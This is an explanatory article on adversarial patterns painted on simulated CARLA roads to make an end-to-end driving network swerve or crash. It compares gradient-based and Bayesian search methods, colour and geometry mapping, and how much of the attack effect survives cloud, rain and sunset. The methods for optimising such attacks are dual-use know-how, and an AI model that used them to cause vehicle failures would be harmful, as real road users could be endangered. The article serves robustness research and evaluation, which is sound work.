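# Do adversarial driving scenarios found in one simulated weather condition still cause failures in others?

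## What does it mean for a driving attack to transfer across weather?

Some researchers use driving simulators to search for attacks, which are small changes to a scene that make an automated driver fail. Weather transfer is the extent to which an attack found in one kind of simulated weather still causes failures in another. Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) measured it in *Finding Adversarial Examples for Simulated Autonomous Driving*. They painted a few coloured rectangles on a virtual road, and a program adjusted the shapes and colours in simulated clear noon conditions to push a car that normally kept to its lane as far off course as possible. They then tested the same rectangles in cloud, rain and a clear sunset. Average penalties fell in all three conditions, but most of the attacks still made the car commit offences.

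The painted road is an adversarial driving scenario, a driving situation that someone has altered to make the automated driver fail. The alteration can be a pattern, an object, or the behaviour of another road user, such as a car that cuts in.

### The simulator and the driver

Most work on this question uses CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine. It draws a town with roads, buildings, signs, vehicles and pedestrians. At each time step, it sends the driving software a camera image, the software returns a steering angle and perhaps a throttle and brake setting, and the simulator computes the car's movement and draws the next image. It also logs lane departures and collisions, so researchers can count failures over thousands of runs without watching them.

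The software under attack in these experiments is usually an end-to-end driver, a learned model that maps camera images, and sometimes other inputs, directly to steering and speed or to a planned path. More conventional software works in stages, for instance finding the lane and the other cars first and then planning a path. Yang and colleagues attacked an end-to-end driver that comes with CARLA and was trained to imitate demonstrations of driving. It senses the road only through a camera, with no laser scanner to check the image against, so anything that alters the image, whether paint or weather, can affect the steering.

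Much of the research on adversarial examples tests single images. Researchers put stickers on a stop sign and count how often a classifier misreads it, or they measure how far an attack lowers a detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for how well it finds objects. In a closed-loop test, the driver's outputs move the car and so change what it sees next. Yang and colleagues give two reasons why an attack that works on single images might fail in a closed-loop test. First, the car sees a fixed pattern through a long series of related views as it approaches, and the pattern has to work across them. Second, once the car begins to drift, its camera shows the drift, and the driver tends to steer back.

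This recovery can be strong. *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019) attributes it to training, in which the developers randomly shifted the car's starting position and the network learned to return to its lane. In one successful attack on a straight road, the running total of the steering angles rose and then dropped sharply as the network steered to correct the error. The final total was close to that of a drive with no attack, although the car had left its path.

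Weather could affect both halves of this loop. Rain may weaken the pattern's effect on the steering, but it may also blur the lane markings that the driver needs in order to recover. A score on single images measures at most the first effect, so a closed-loop result is better evidence about driving.

### How CARLA sets the weather

CARLA represents weather as a list of numbers that the user can change at any time. According to CARLA's *Python API reference*, the sun's altitude runs from −90 degrees (midnight) to 90 degrees (midday), and cloudiness, precipitation, surface water and fog density each run from 0 to 100. Other settings control wind, road wetness and the distance at which fog begins. The settings are independent, so turning up the rain does not fill the puddles or wet the road, and a user who wants a believable storm has to script it. The puddles come from a fixed noise pattern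 and always appear in the same places, so a figure painted on the road that is under water in one run will be under water in every run with the same setting.

These settings change only what the colour camera records, not the physics or the other sensors. CARLA's separate guide, *1st. World and client*, also states this. Tyres grip a flooded road as well as a dry one, so heavier rain does not lengthen the braking distance. If an attack works at noon but fails in the rain, the cause must be the images and how the driver interpreted them, barring chance differences in the traffic. The settings therefore isolate the effect of weather on vision, but they simulate a real storm poorly. At night, street lamps come on automatically once the sun's altitude drops below zero, but vehicle lights stay off until the user's script turns them on.

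A preset is a named bundle of these numbers. CARLA's reference lists fourteen, seven at noon and the matching seven at sunset. The source code of a programming library for controlling the simulator, docs.rs' *carla 0.14.1*, reproduces the values behind them and adds a set for night:

| Preset | Sun altitude (degrees) | Cloudiness | Precipitation | Surface water | Fog density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
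| Clear noon | 45 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloudy noon | 45 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Soft rain, noon | 45 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 3 |
| Mid rain, noon | 45 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 3 |
| Hard rain, noon | 45 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 7 |
| Clear sunset | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Clear night | −90 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The names are a little misleading, since the sun is only halfway up the sky at "noon" and still 15 degrees above the horizon at "sunset". Clear sunset differs from clear noon only in the sun's height, so comparing the two isolates the effect of a lower sun. The rain presets change cloud, rain, surface water and wind together, so any of these could cause a failure under "mid rain". The values in the table come from recent releases of CARLA. Yang and colleagues ran a build that Boloor and colleagues had modified from the much older version 0.8.2, so their cloudy noon, rainy noon and clear sunset may have used different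 values.

Some researchers skip the presets and draw each setting at random from a range. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, recorded CARLA traffic in clear weather and replayed it in rain, in fog and at night. Their rain had a precipitation value between 60 and 100 and a surface-water value between 50 and 90, which would exclude CARLA's soft-rain preset, so two studies that both test "rain" may be testing different conditions. Their replay also forced every vehicle and pedestrian back into its recorded position, because they wanted matching pairs of images for training other models. A closed-loop attack test repeats the scene and the attack pattern but lets the attacked car take a different path.

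### Source, target and score

The source condition is the simulated weather and light in which researchers optimise the attack. A target condition is a different simulated weather and light in which they test the attack unchanged. Yang and colleagues use clear noon as the source and cloudy noon, rainy noon and clear sunset as the targets. They leave the attack unchanged because tuning a new pattern at sunset would show whether the driver is vulnerable at sunset, not whether the noon pattern still works.

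Comparing conditions requires a score, and the literature uses two, one that rises as driving gets worse and one that falls. Yang and colleagues use the first kind, an infraction penalty. Following the rules of a 2019 competition for CARLA drivers, they add 2 points for a lane violation, 6 for hitting a static object or another vehicle, and 9 for hitting a pedestrian. A car that crosses the centre line and hits an oncoming vehicle therefore gets 8 points. Such collisions depend partly on chance, because the simulator places cars and pedestrians at random, so they ran each attack ten times in each scenario and averaged the results. They also measured, on empty roads, how far the car strayed from the path it took without the pattern.

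Later studies often report CARLA's driving score, where a high number means good driving and a successful attack brings it down. It is the percentage of the route that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with every offence. Under CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each offence multiplies the factor by a fixed amount: 0.50 for a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle, 0.65 for a static object, 0.70 for a red light and 0.80 for a stop sign. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replace the multiplication with

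penalty factor = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of offences),

where the coefficient is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object, with smaller values for lesser offences. Take a car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle and one pedestrian. It has 15 penalty points in the older scheme, a driving score of 100 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 30 under version 1.0, and 100 / (1 + 0.70 + 1.0), or about 37, under version 2.1.

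The CARLA team dropped the multiplicative scoring formula because it rewarded drivers for stopping early. Suppose a car hits two vehicles in each half of its route. Under version 1.0, it scores 18 if it stops halfway and 13 if it finishes. Under version 2.1, it scores about 21 if it stops halfway and 26 if it finishes.

An attack can score quite differently under the two schemes. A pattern that makes the car halt in the middle of an empty road incurs none of the three penalties above, but the car doesn't finish its route and so loses a large part of its driving score. A brief swerve over the centre line incurs 2 penalty points but may hardly affect the driving score, which has no coefficient for lane departures and only leaves out the distance driven off the road.

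The retention ratio compresses a comparison between two conditions into one number:

retention ratio = attack's score in the target condition / attack's score in the source condition.

An attack that averages 6 penalty points at clear noon and 4.5 under cloud would have a retention ratio of 0.75 (4.5 ÷ 6). A ratio of 1 means the average is unchanged, though the scores of individual drives may differ. The ratio can exceed 1, for example if the car swerves equally far in both conditions but meets more traffic in the second.

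A transfer ratio based on the driving score should divide the drop in score that the attack causes in the new weather by the drop it causes in the original weather. Suppose an attack lowers the score from 90 to 40 at noon and from 80 to 60 in rain. The drops are 50 and 20 points, so the ratio is 0.4. Dividing the attacked scores, 60 by 40, gives 1.5, which wrongly suggests that the attack is stronger in rain. Computing each drop requires a baseline score from the same scene in the same weather without the pattern. A ratio of raw penalty points omits that baseline, so it can count failures caused by the weather as effects of the attack.

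### Other things called transfer

In research on adversarial examples, "transfer" often means that an attack on one model also fools another, and Boloor and colleagues use the word this way. CARLA came with two trained driving models, one that learned from human demonstrations and one trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the same painted lines caused infractions in both, though the reinforcement learning model was more vulnerable.

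Transfer to another simulator would keep the nominal weather but change the software that draws the scene and moves the car. Transfer to the real road changes almost everything, including the camera, the paint, the light and the grip of the tyres. Shapiro and colleagues describe CARLA's images as low in photorealism, and Yang and colleagues say that their method cannot be used in its current form to cause accidents, because its patterns exist only in simulation. Even their clear-noon result involves a small transfer, since they searched using recorded frames with the pattern pasted in and used the simulator's own rendering only in the final test.

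Weather transfer is narrower than any of these because the driver, map, route, pattern and rendering engine all stay the same. Only the simulated sky and its effects on the picture change. A pattern that causes failures in every weather preset could still have no effect on a different network or on a real street.

### Black lines on a virtual road

Boloor, He and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, wanted an attack that altered the road itself, was simple to make, looked innocent and had a physical consequence such as a crash. They began with plain black lines, which resemble tyre marks and would confuse few human drivers. They laid a square canvas across the lane and drew one line or a parallel pair on it, varying the position and angle and, for pairs, the gap between the lines. For a right-hand bend, they tried 375 versions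 of the double line.

Right turns were the easiest to disrupt. In one example, the network steered right (+0.58) on the clean road but left (−0.18) when lines were painted on it. The team traced the network's strongest signals back to the input image and found that the painted lines had replaced the yellow centre line as the dominant feature. This pattern resembled the one from an ordinary left turn, where the kerb dominates and the steering was −0.24. They suspect that the network responded to the painted lines as if they were a kerb.

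The longer paper from the same year replaced the exhaustive sweep with Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose the next pattern to try. With the best of three objectives, the car collided in 95.2% of 600 runs on the right turn and 7.5% of runs on the straight road. It never collided on the left turn, but it entered the opposite lane in 99.8% of runs there.

Both papers list clear sky, rain and sunset among the conditions the researchers varied, but neither reports results by weather. They break down the offences by type of turn, driver, map and number of lines, and the longer paper also does so by search method and objective. None of these breakdowns shows how a given pattern fared in rain compared with clear sky. The researchers also did not search in one weather and test in others, so there is no source condition from which to measure transfer.

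Boloor and colleagues' first paper describes certain double-line patterns, with rotations between 90 and 115 degrees, as the "most robust", and defines robust attacks as those that would perform well in different environmental conditions. But its evidence is a chart of collisions against pattern number, with no separate figures for each weather condition. The longer paper repeats the analysis and omits the reference to environmental conditions. A year later, three of the same researchers worked with Yang on the coloured rectangles. They searched for attacks only at clear noon and reported the penalties for cloud, rain and sunset separately.

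## How was an attack tuned to clear noon?

Searching for a damaging pattern means trying hundreds of candidates, and testing each one in CARLA requires driving the road again. Yang and colleagues avoided most of that driving by pasting candidate patterns into frames from a few drives recorded at clear noon and computing which changes of shape and colour would alter the steering most. This made the search fast, but it also tuned every pattern to the light in those recordings.

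### The driver and its forty stretches of road

*CARLA* (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017) describes how the network that Yang and colleagues attacked was trained. The network learned from about 14 hours of driving in one virtual town. A human provided a fifth of the demonstrations, and the rest came from an automated agent with direct access to its lane and the positions of other cars. At each step, the network receives a camera image shrunk to 200 by 88 pixels, the car's speed and a route command, such as turning left at the next intersection. It outputs steering, throttle and brake, and the attack targets only the steering.

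The training drives used four kinds of weather: clear day, clear sunset, daytime rain and the wet period after daytime rain. The developers held back two other conditions for testing, including cloudy daytime. If the weather names mean the same thing in both papers, cloudy noon was the only condition in the transfer experiment that this driver had not trained in. New weather alone seems to have little effect on its performance. On the developers' hardest task, driving through traffic in the town it had trained in, it completed 83% of trips in the training weather and 82% in the held-back weather.

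The network also learned to steer back into its lane from these demonstrations. At random moments, Dosovitskiy and colleagues pushed the steering off course for half a second to two seconds, so the recordings included a driver returning to the lane.

Yang and colleagues used 40 scenarios in which the driver committed no offences on the unmodified road. The car should go straight in 16 of them, veer left in 12 and veer right in 12. Each run starts at a fixed point and ends when the car reaches its destination or runs out of time.

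Each pattern consists of one to five rectangles on a 400-by-400-pixel canvas, which CARLA lays over the road. Four numbers set a rectangle's shape (width, length, sideways offset and rotation) and three set its colour (red, green and blue), so a pattern has from 7 to 35 adjustable numbers. The team also tried a single black rectangle, for which the program adjusted only the shape.

### Pasting a pattern into recorded frames

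Scoring a candidate pattern requires an image of what the camera would see with that pattern on the road. Getting the exact image takes a simulator run, because the view depends on how the pattern changes the car's path. Yang and colleagues instead approximated it from three drives along the unmodified road. The network steered normally in one drive. In the other two, the researchers added small random deviations to its steering, always to the left in one and always to the right in the other, so the recordings include views from a car that is already leaving its usual path.

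In the final tests at clear noon, patterns with five rectangles averaged 4.17 penalty points when built from the normal drive alone and 6.65 when built from all three drives. Using five or seven drives gave no further gain (6.29 and 6.26).

The team then needed a mapping for each recorded frame that matches each road pixel to the point on the canvas it shows. Because the road is flat, they could use a homography, the standard transformation between two views of the same flat surface. To fit it, they repeated each of the three drives 12 times with five coloured dots on the canvas, which gave them 60 known points for each frame.

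The colours needed a mapping too, because the camera does not record paint in the exact colour that the program specifies. The lighting and the simulated camera both change it. The team ran the normal drive another 22 times, each time with the whole canvas in a different strong colour, and compared the colours they had specified with the colours in the frames. They then fitted a linear rule by least squares:

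camera colour = C x + b

Here x holds the red, green and blue values of the paint, C is a 3 × 3 matrix and b holds three offsets. The diagonal entries of C scale each colour channel, the other entries mix the channels, and b is the colour that pure black paint would have on camera. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C keeps 60% of each channel and b adds 30 to each. Pure red paint, (255, 0, 0), would then appear as a duller red, (183, 30, 30).

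The same C and b apply to every frame of all three drives, so the rule assumes that the light on the canvas is uniform. If a building shaded half of a rectangle, the program would still paste both halves in one colour.

With the two mappings, the program can build an approximate frame for any candidate pattern:

I(n) = (1 − Σₖ Vₖ(G(n))) Ĩ(n) + Σₖ Vₖ(G(n)) (C xₖ + b)

- n is a pixel, Ĩ(n) is its colour in the recorded frame, and I(n) is its colour once the pattern is in place.
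- G(n) is the point on the canvas that the pixel shows, according to the geometric mapping for that frame.
- Vₖ is the visible share of rectangle k at that point. It is 1 inside the rectangle, 0 outside it or where a later rectangle covers it, and a fraction along the edges.
- xₖ is the paint colour of rectangle k, so C xₖ + b is the colour that the camera should record.

Every pixel is a weighted average of the recorded road and the mapped paint. If a rectangle covers a quarter of a pixel, that pixel is three quarters road and one quarter paint.

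### Following the gradient

The search looks for the pattern that changes the steering most over the recorded drives:

maximise over Φ: Σₜ δ( D(Iₜ(Φ)), D(Ĩₜ) )

Φ stands for all the numbers that describe the pattern, and t for one of the drives. D is the driving network, which turns a sequence of frames into a sequence of steering angles. It runs once on the frames with the pattern, Iₜ(Φ), and once on the original frames, Ĩₜ. δ measures the difference between the two resulting sequences of steering angles. The formula does not include collisions or lane violations, and there were no other cars or pedestrians during the search. The penalty points come only from the later test drives.

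The team solved this problem twice for each scenario. One version combined the normal drive with the drive that drifted right and rewarded extra steering to the right. The other combined the normal drive with the drive that drifted left and rewarded steering to the left. They paired the drives this way because a pattern meant to push the car right will mostly be seen from a car that is already drifting right. They then kept whichever pattern changed the steering more. Putting all three drives into a single problem gave almost the same penalty with five rectangles (6.54 against 6.65), but a lower penalty with three (5.28 against 6.04).

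Every step from paint to steering is now a formula, so the program can calculate how a small change in the paint would alter the steering. It starts with backpropagation, the usual method for training neural networks, which gives the effect of each pixel. For the colour of rectangle k, it then combines those effects:

gradient for xₖ = Σ Cᵀ ( Σₙ Vₖ(G(n)) × gradient for I(n) )

The inner sum adds up the effects of all pixels where the rectangle is visible. Cᵀ, the transpose of the colour matrix, converts that total from camera colours back to paint colours. The outer sum adds the results across all frames and drives.

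Shapes are harder to adjust because the mask that marks the inside of a rectangle generally has no usable derivative. The team worked around this by drawing the pattern at two neighbouring values of a parameter such as width, and treating anything in between as a blend of the two pictures. The difference between the pictures shows whether to widen or narrow the pattern. The program adjusted each of four random starting patterns over 250 rounds, 1,000 in all, without running the simulator.

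### The slower alternative

Yang and colleagues compared their method with the Bayesian optimisation of Boloor and colleagues, which needs no gradients and treats the simulator as a black box. After each test drive, the program updates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a predicted score and an uncertainty for every pattern not yet tried. It next tries the pattern with the largest expected improvement:

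u(p) = E[ max(0, f(p) − y) ]

Here p is a candidate pattern, f(p) is its score, which is still uncertain, and y is the best score so far. A pattern can rank highly because its predicted score is high or because the prediction is very uncertain. In Boloor and colleagues' experiments, one drive took 20 to 40 seconds, so they wanted to learn as much as possible from each. Trying a regular grid of patterns with just two independent lines would have taken 12,960 drives, or about 45 days.

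Yang and colleagues gave each method 1,000 optimisation steps per scenario. Bayesian optimisation runs a simulated drive at every step, and its first 400 steps test random patterns. The gradient method uses the simulator only to prepare its frames, which takes 36 runs for the dots, 22 for the colours and 3 for the recordings.

| Clear noon | Bayesian optimisation | Gradient method |
|---|---|---|
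| Simulator runs per scenario | 1,000 | 61 |
| Time per scenario | 7 to 25 hours | up to 2.5 hours |
| Mean penalty, one coloured rectangle | 4.30 | 5.20 |
| Mean penalty, five rectangles | 4.73 | 6.65 |
| Five rectangles, straight roads | 1.69 | 4.86 |
| Five rectangles, left bends | 5.60 | 6.65 |
| Five rectangles, right bends | 7.92 | 9.04 |

The additional rectangles did little to improve Bayesian optimisation. A thousand drives can sample only a tiny part of a 35-dimensional space, whereas a gradient shows how to change all 35 numbers at once. The gap is widest on straight roads, where the gradient method found patterns nearly three times as harmful as those found by Bayesian optimisation. A tester using only Bayesian optimisation, the slower method, would have underestimated the danger there and concluded that the driver was fairly safe.

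The comparison may somewhat overstate the gradient method's advantage. By Yang and colleagues' description, both methods used a measure that adds up signed differences in steering, so a swerve to the left and a correction to the right cancel out. This matters little with recorded frames, because the recorded car cannot correct its course in response to the pattern, but it can matter a great deal in live drives. When Boloor and colleagues optimised the plain sum of steering angles on a right turn, the car collided in 9.5% of runs, about a tenth of the rate they reached with their best objective, which adds up absolute differences. Bayesian optimisation with that objective might have narrowed the gap in results, though not in running time.

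### How noon enters the search

The objective depends on clear noon in three ways. The recorded frames, Ĩ, show asphalt, lane markings and sky in that light. The colour mapping, C and b, describes how paint looks at noon. The baseline, D(Ĩ), is the network's steering at noon. The geometric mapping depends only on the camera's position.

The sum includes no frames from cloud, rain or sunset, so if two patterns change the steering equally at noon, the search ranks them equally, even if one would lose its effect on a wet road. The colour gradient also contains C, so the program picks the paint that will look most disruptive after noon light has altered it. At sunset, the same paint would appear to the camera in a different colour, and the asphalt next to it would also look different.

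Most of these noon patterns also caused offences in the other conditions, although the search did not aim for that. Pasting cannot fully explain why average penalties fell there, because they also fell for the patterns found by Bayesian optimisation. CARLA rendered every frame of that search, so those patterns did not depend on a fitted colour mapping. Both methods searched in only one weather condition.

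Work on real road signs gives some idea of how much the colour mapping matters. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, pasted adversarial patches onto 14,651 signs in street photographs and adjusted the colours with a simpler linear rule:

relit patch = α × patch + β

They estimated a separate α (contrast) and β (brightness) for each sign because lighting varies between photographs. To check the rule, they photographed 44 signs with and without a printed patch. The rule reproduced the patch's pixel values about as well as or better than the alternatives they tried. Without the relighting, the average precision of two detectors under attack fell by another 17 and 15 percentage points, which made the patches look far more dangerous than they were. Changing the geometric mapping had a smaller effect.

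These figures come from still images of signs, so they do not carry over to a car following a road. They do support the linear form of Yang and colleagues' rule, and they suggest that a rule fitted in one light will be wrong in another. Yang and colleagues needed only one C and one b because their whole search took place at noon. Including sunset would have required new recordings and a second set of colour runs.

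### Criticism of pasted patterns

Several later papers object to pasting itself. Phute, Hull and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Rendering Powered End-to-End Adversarial Attack Evaluation*, point out that researchers usually optimise a patch outside the simulator and lay it over a coloured placeholder in finished images. The scene's lighting and materials then don't affect the patch. Once placed in the simulator as a real object, it looks different and often stops working. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *ALLUDE*, which presents a successor system.

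Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, measured how much of its effect a patch can lose in this way. They tested a vehicle and pedestrian detector on 20 CARLA scenes and rendered every finished patch in CARLA as part of the scene. The detector's average precision was about 44% with harmless patches and still 38.73% with patches optimised without CARLA's renderer in the loop. When the team rendered the patch in CARLA at every step of the search and used a simple perspective warp only to estimate the gradient, the resulting patches lowered the precision to zero.

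Tests with pasted patches can also be misleading at some viewing angles. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) compared pasted patches with photographs of printed ones in seven real places. The attack had the same outcome with both in 93.54% of cases overall, but in close, oblique views the pasted patch could succeed often where the printed one almost never worked.

The noon experiment is less exposed to this criticism, because CARLA itself rendered the patterns in the drives that produced the penalties. An error in the pasting could therefore have made the patterns weaker than they could have been, but it could not have inflated the scores. The researchers had also fitted the geometry frame by frame and corrected the colours, and the penalties at noon indicate that the patterns still worked well when rendered. There is still some doubt about the final drives, because the canvas is a separate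 surface with its own material and may not darken or shine in rain as the surrounding asphalt does.

Researchers still use recorded images because doing so takes few resources. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a study of newer CARLA drivers, recorded each driver passing the target five times on one road and eight times at a turn, where the drives varied more. It then optimised the patches on those images.

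Phute and colleagues offer an alternative called UNDREAM, which they released in October 2025. It links Unreal Engine 5, a newer version of the engine that CARLA's established releases use, to Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer. A differentiable renderer can calculate how each pixel would respond to a change in an object's surface, which Unreal cannot do. For every frame, UNDREAM builds a copy of the scene in Mitsuba with the camera and the object in matching positions. The search then repeats a cycle:

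1. Unreal renders the scene with the current texture, including its light and weather.
2. The model under attack processes the images, and the program computes how far the result is from the attacker's goal.
3. Mitsuba traces the resulting gradients back to the texture and updates it.
4. The new texture goes onto the object in Unreal, ready for the next round.

This removes the need to fit C and b, since Unreal recomputes the texture's appearance in each round. It also works on curved objects such as cars and umbrellas, which a flat mapping cannot handle. In the team's demonstration, the strongest attacks reduced a model's classification accuracy from 100% to 9.5%.

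That demonstration covers detection and classification along preset camera paths. An attack on a driving model would still have to deal with a car that changes its path in response to the texture. Yang and colleagues recorded their three drives to address this problem. Even with better rendering, someone still has to choose the weather in which to optimise the texture. A texture optimised in UNDREAM under a noon sun is still tuned to noon, and it might fit that light even more closely than a pasted texture does.

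## How much of the effect survived cloud, rain and sunset?

At clear noon, patterns of five coloured rectangles led to an average of 6.65 penalty points per drive. The same patterns led to 5.87 points under cloud, 5.26 in rain and 4.37 at a clear sunset. These results come from the revised version of a paper that Yang, Boloor and colleagues (2020) first released as *Finding Physical Adversarial Examples for Autonomous Driving*. The first version used a slightly different search and reported different scores in each weather condition, so it serves as a partial repeat of the experiment.

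The revised results for both search methods, averaged over ten drives in each of the 40 scenarios, are:

| Five rectangles, with traffic | Clear noon | Cloudy noon | Rainy noon | Clear sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient method, mean penalty | 6.65 | 5.87 | 5.26 | 4.37 |
| Share of noon penalty retained | 100% | 88% | 79% | 66% |
| Bayesian optimisation, mean penalty | 4.73 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 2.67 |
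| Share of noon penalty retained | 100% | 75% | 81% | 56% |

The percentages are retention ratios. For the gradient method at sunset, the calculation is

retention ratio = 4.37 / 6.65 = 0.657, or about 66%.

The Bayesian optimisation patterns kept about 56% of their noon effect at sunset (2.67 / 4.73 = 0.564). The gradient patterns kept a larger share but lost more points (2.28 against 2.06), because their effect at noon was larger. Even at sunset, they did nearly as much damage as the Bayesian patterns did at noon, the condition for which both methods had optimised.

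Rain weakened the gradient patterns more than cloud did, but cloud weakened the Bayesian patterns more than rain did. Sunset weakened both types least.

All of these ratios assume that the car would have driven as cleanly on the unmodified road in cloud, rain and sunset as it did at noon. Yang and colleagues published no scores that would confirm this.

### The ranking on empty roads

Because collisions with other road users depend partly on luck, Yang and colleagues also scored the patterns on empty roads. There they recorded both the penalty and the car's deviation from its usual path:

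deviation = (1 / 2T) Σₜ [ d(aₜ, B) + d(bₜ, A) ]

A is the car's path with the pattern on the road, and B is its path without the pattern. The points aₜ and bₜ are the car's positions on those paths at time t, d is the distance from a position to the nearest point on the other path, and T is the number of time steps. The sum covers only the time when the painted stretch would be in view on an ordinary drive. Because d is measured to the nearest point, a car that brakes or speeds up without leaving its usual line scores close to zero. A swerve raises the deviation whether or not it leads to an offence.

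The revised paper breaks the empty-road penalty at noon down by type of road. Weighting the types by their 16, 12 and 12 scenarios gives an overall average of about 4.55. For the gradient method with five rectangles, the three measures compare as follows, with the share retained in brackets:

| Measure | Clear noon | Cloudy noon | Rainy noon | Clear sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty with traffic | 6.65 | 5.87 (88%) | 5.26 (79%) | 4.37 (66%) |
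| Penalty on empty roads | 4.55 | 3.15 (69%) | 3.80 (84%) | 2.75 (60%) |
| Path deviation | 1.33 | 1.19 (89%) | 1.24 (93%) | 1.02 (77%) |

With traffic, the patterns kept more of their effect under cloud than in rain, but both empty-road measures showed the reverse. The high score under cloud in the first row must therefore come from collisions with other road users. Traffic added 2.72 points under cloud, compared with 2.10 at noon, 1.46 in rain and 1.62 at sunset.

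The gap between cloud and rain on empty roads is also smaller than it looks. Penalties are whole points, and multiplying each of the three target averages by 40 gives a whole number (126, 152 and 110). This suggests that Yang and colleagues drove each scenario once per weather when there was no traffic to randomise. If so, cloud and rain differ by 26 points in total, and 24 of those could come from three roads where the car drove cleanly under cloud but crossed the line and hit something in rain.

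Deviation fell by a smaller proportion than penalties in all three conditions, as one would expect when penalties apply only past a threshold. Suppose a pattern pushes the car 1.2 metres sideways at noon and 1.0 metre at sunset, and the car crosses the line at 1.1 metres. The deviation falls by a sixth, but the penalty falls from 2 points to none. A drop in the penalty is therefore a poor measure of how much the pattern's effect on steering weakened.

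### The earlier version of the search

In the first version of the paper, the gradient method used four recorded drives for each road, a normal one and three with random noise added to the steering, instead of the revised method's three. The driver and the weather conditions were the same, and so was the split of 40 scenarios into road types, but the search found different patterns. The first version's penalties with traffic, for every number of rectangles, were:

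| Rectangles | Gradient: noon | Cloud | Rain | Sunset | Bayesian: noon | Cloud | Rain | Sunset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black | 3.97 | 3.89 | 3.87 | 2.60 | 3.84 | 2.29 | 2.69 | 2.41 |
| 1, coloured | 5.21 | 3.28 | 3.33 | 3.28 | 4.30 | 3.19 | 2.98 | 3.36 |
| 2 | 6.40 | 5.29 | 5.03 | 3.75 | 4.50 | 2.87 | 4.03 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 6.03 | 4.85 | 5.61 | 3.60 | 4.53 | 3.06 | 3.28 | 2.60 |
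| 4 | 6.40 | 5.80 | 5.67 | 4.41 | 3.69 | 2.39 | 3.18 | 2.38 |
| 5 | 7.43 | 5.50 | 5.53 | 5.65 | 4.70 | 3.56 | 3.81 | 2.67 |

The two versions report almost identical Bayesian results for five rectangles, but their gradient results differ. The first version's gradient search found five-rectangle patterns that did more damage at noon than the revised ones (7.43 against 6.65). These patterns retained about 74% of that damage under cloud and in rain, and 76% at sunset. Sunset therefore weakened them slightly less than cloud or rain did, although it weakened the revised patterns the most.

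On empty roads, however, the same five-rectangle patterns scored 4.35 under cloud, 3.95 in rain and 2.60 at sunset. Adding traffic raised the sunset score by about 3 points, nearly twice the increase for the revised patterns. A general tendency to hit other cars at sunset wouldn't explain this difference, because it should have raised both scores by similar amounts. The exact path of the swerve may matter, since it determines whether the car meets other traffic, but this can't be checked from the published averages.

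On empty roads, sunset produced the lowest gradient penalty and the lowest path deviation for every number of rectangles in the first version, and for five rectangles in the revised version. So the evidence is fairly good that a low sun weakens these patterns more than cloud or rain does, at least for this driver. The order of cloud and rain is less clear, because with five rectangles on empty roads, cloud protected the car less than rain did in the first version but more than rain did in the revised one.

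### Strength at noon and the share retained

Measured in points, attacks that were strong at noon broadly kept working in other weather. Averaged over cloud, rain and sunset, the first version's gradient patterns scored 3.45 with one black rectangle, 4.69 with two coloured ones and 5.56 with five. They also beat the Bayesian patterns in 17 of 18 comparisons. The exception was a single coloured rectangle at sunset, where the gradient pattern scored 3.28 and the Bayesian pattern 3.36.

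The share of the noon penalty that each attack kept does not follow the same pattern. The black rectangle, the weakest gradient attack at noon, kept 98% of its penalty under cloud and 97% in rain, more than any other gradient attack. The single coloured rectangle did more damage at noon but kept only about 63% in each of the three conditions. The gradient patterns kept the larger share in 11 of the 18 comparisons between methods, not much more than half.

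Part of this comes from how the ratio is calculated. Each ratio divides by the noon score, so if a set of patterns happened to do unusually well in its noon drives, its ratios will be low in every other condition. This may be one reason why the five-rectangle patterns from the first version, which had the highest noon score in either paper, retained less of their effect under cloud than the revised ones. A fair test of whether strong attacks transfer better would need separate noon and target scores for each attack, and preferably a second set of noon drives.

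The choice of colour may be a more specific reason. On empty roads at noon, the coloured rectangle scored about 4.2 and the black one about 2.75, again weighted by road type. Under cloud, they scored 2.45 and 2.40. Choosing the colour therefore added about 1.5 points in noon light, for which the program had chosen it, but almost nothing under cloud. It added 0.65 points in rain and 0.75 at sunset.

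That result is consistent with the search having fitted its colour mapping at noon, but it comes from one set of patterns and probably from single drives. The gains carried over better with more rectangles. Going from one coloured rectangle to five raised the empty-road penalty from 2.45 to 4.35 under cloud and from 2.95 to 3.95 in rain.

The penalty in the rain measures how dangerous a pattern is in the rain, and more elaborate patterns generally had higher penalties there. The ratio has the narrower use of estimating how much a test run only at noon would overstate or understate the danger in other conditions. Neither version of the experiment supports a single correction factor. In the first version alone, the gradient method's ratios with traffic range from 59% to 98%.

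### How many attacks still worked?

Yang and colleagues conclude that "most of the attacks induce infractions" in the new conditions, especially when the patterns have more rectangles. But their tables report average penalties, which don't show how many attacks worked. An average of 4.37 at sunset amounts to about 175 points over 40 scenarios. If every successful attack made the car cross the line and hit a vehicle, for 8 points, about 22 of the 40 worked, just over half. If the successful attacks drew the same penalty as the average pattern on right-hand bends at noon (9.04 points), as few as 19 or 20 could have worked. If many of them caused only a lane violation in some of the ten drives, nearly all 40 could have worked.

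Neither paper reports how many attacks succeeded, though the team had the score of every scenario and may well have counted them. The papers also don't specify whether an attack that causes an offence in, say, one drive out of ten counts as a success.

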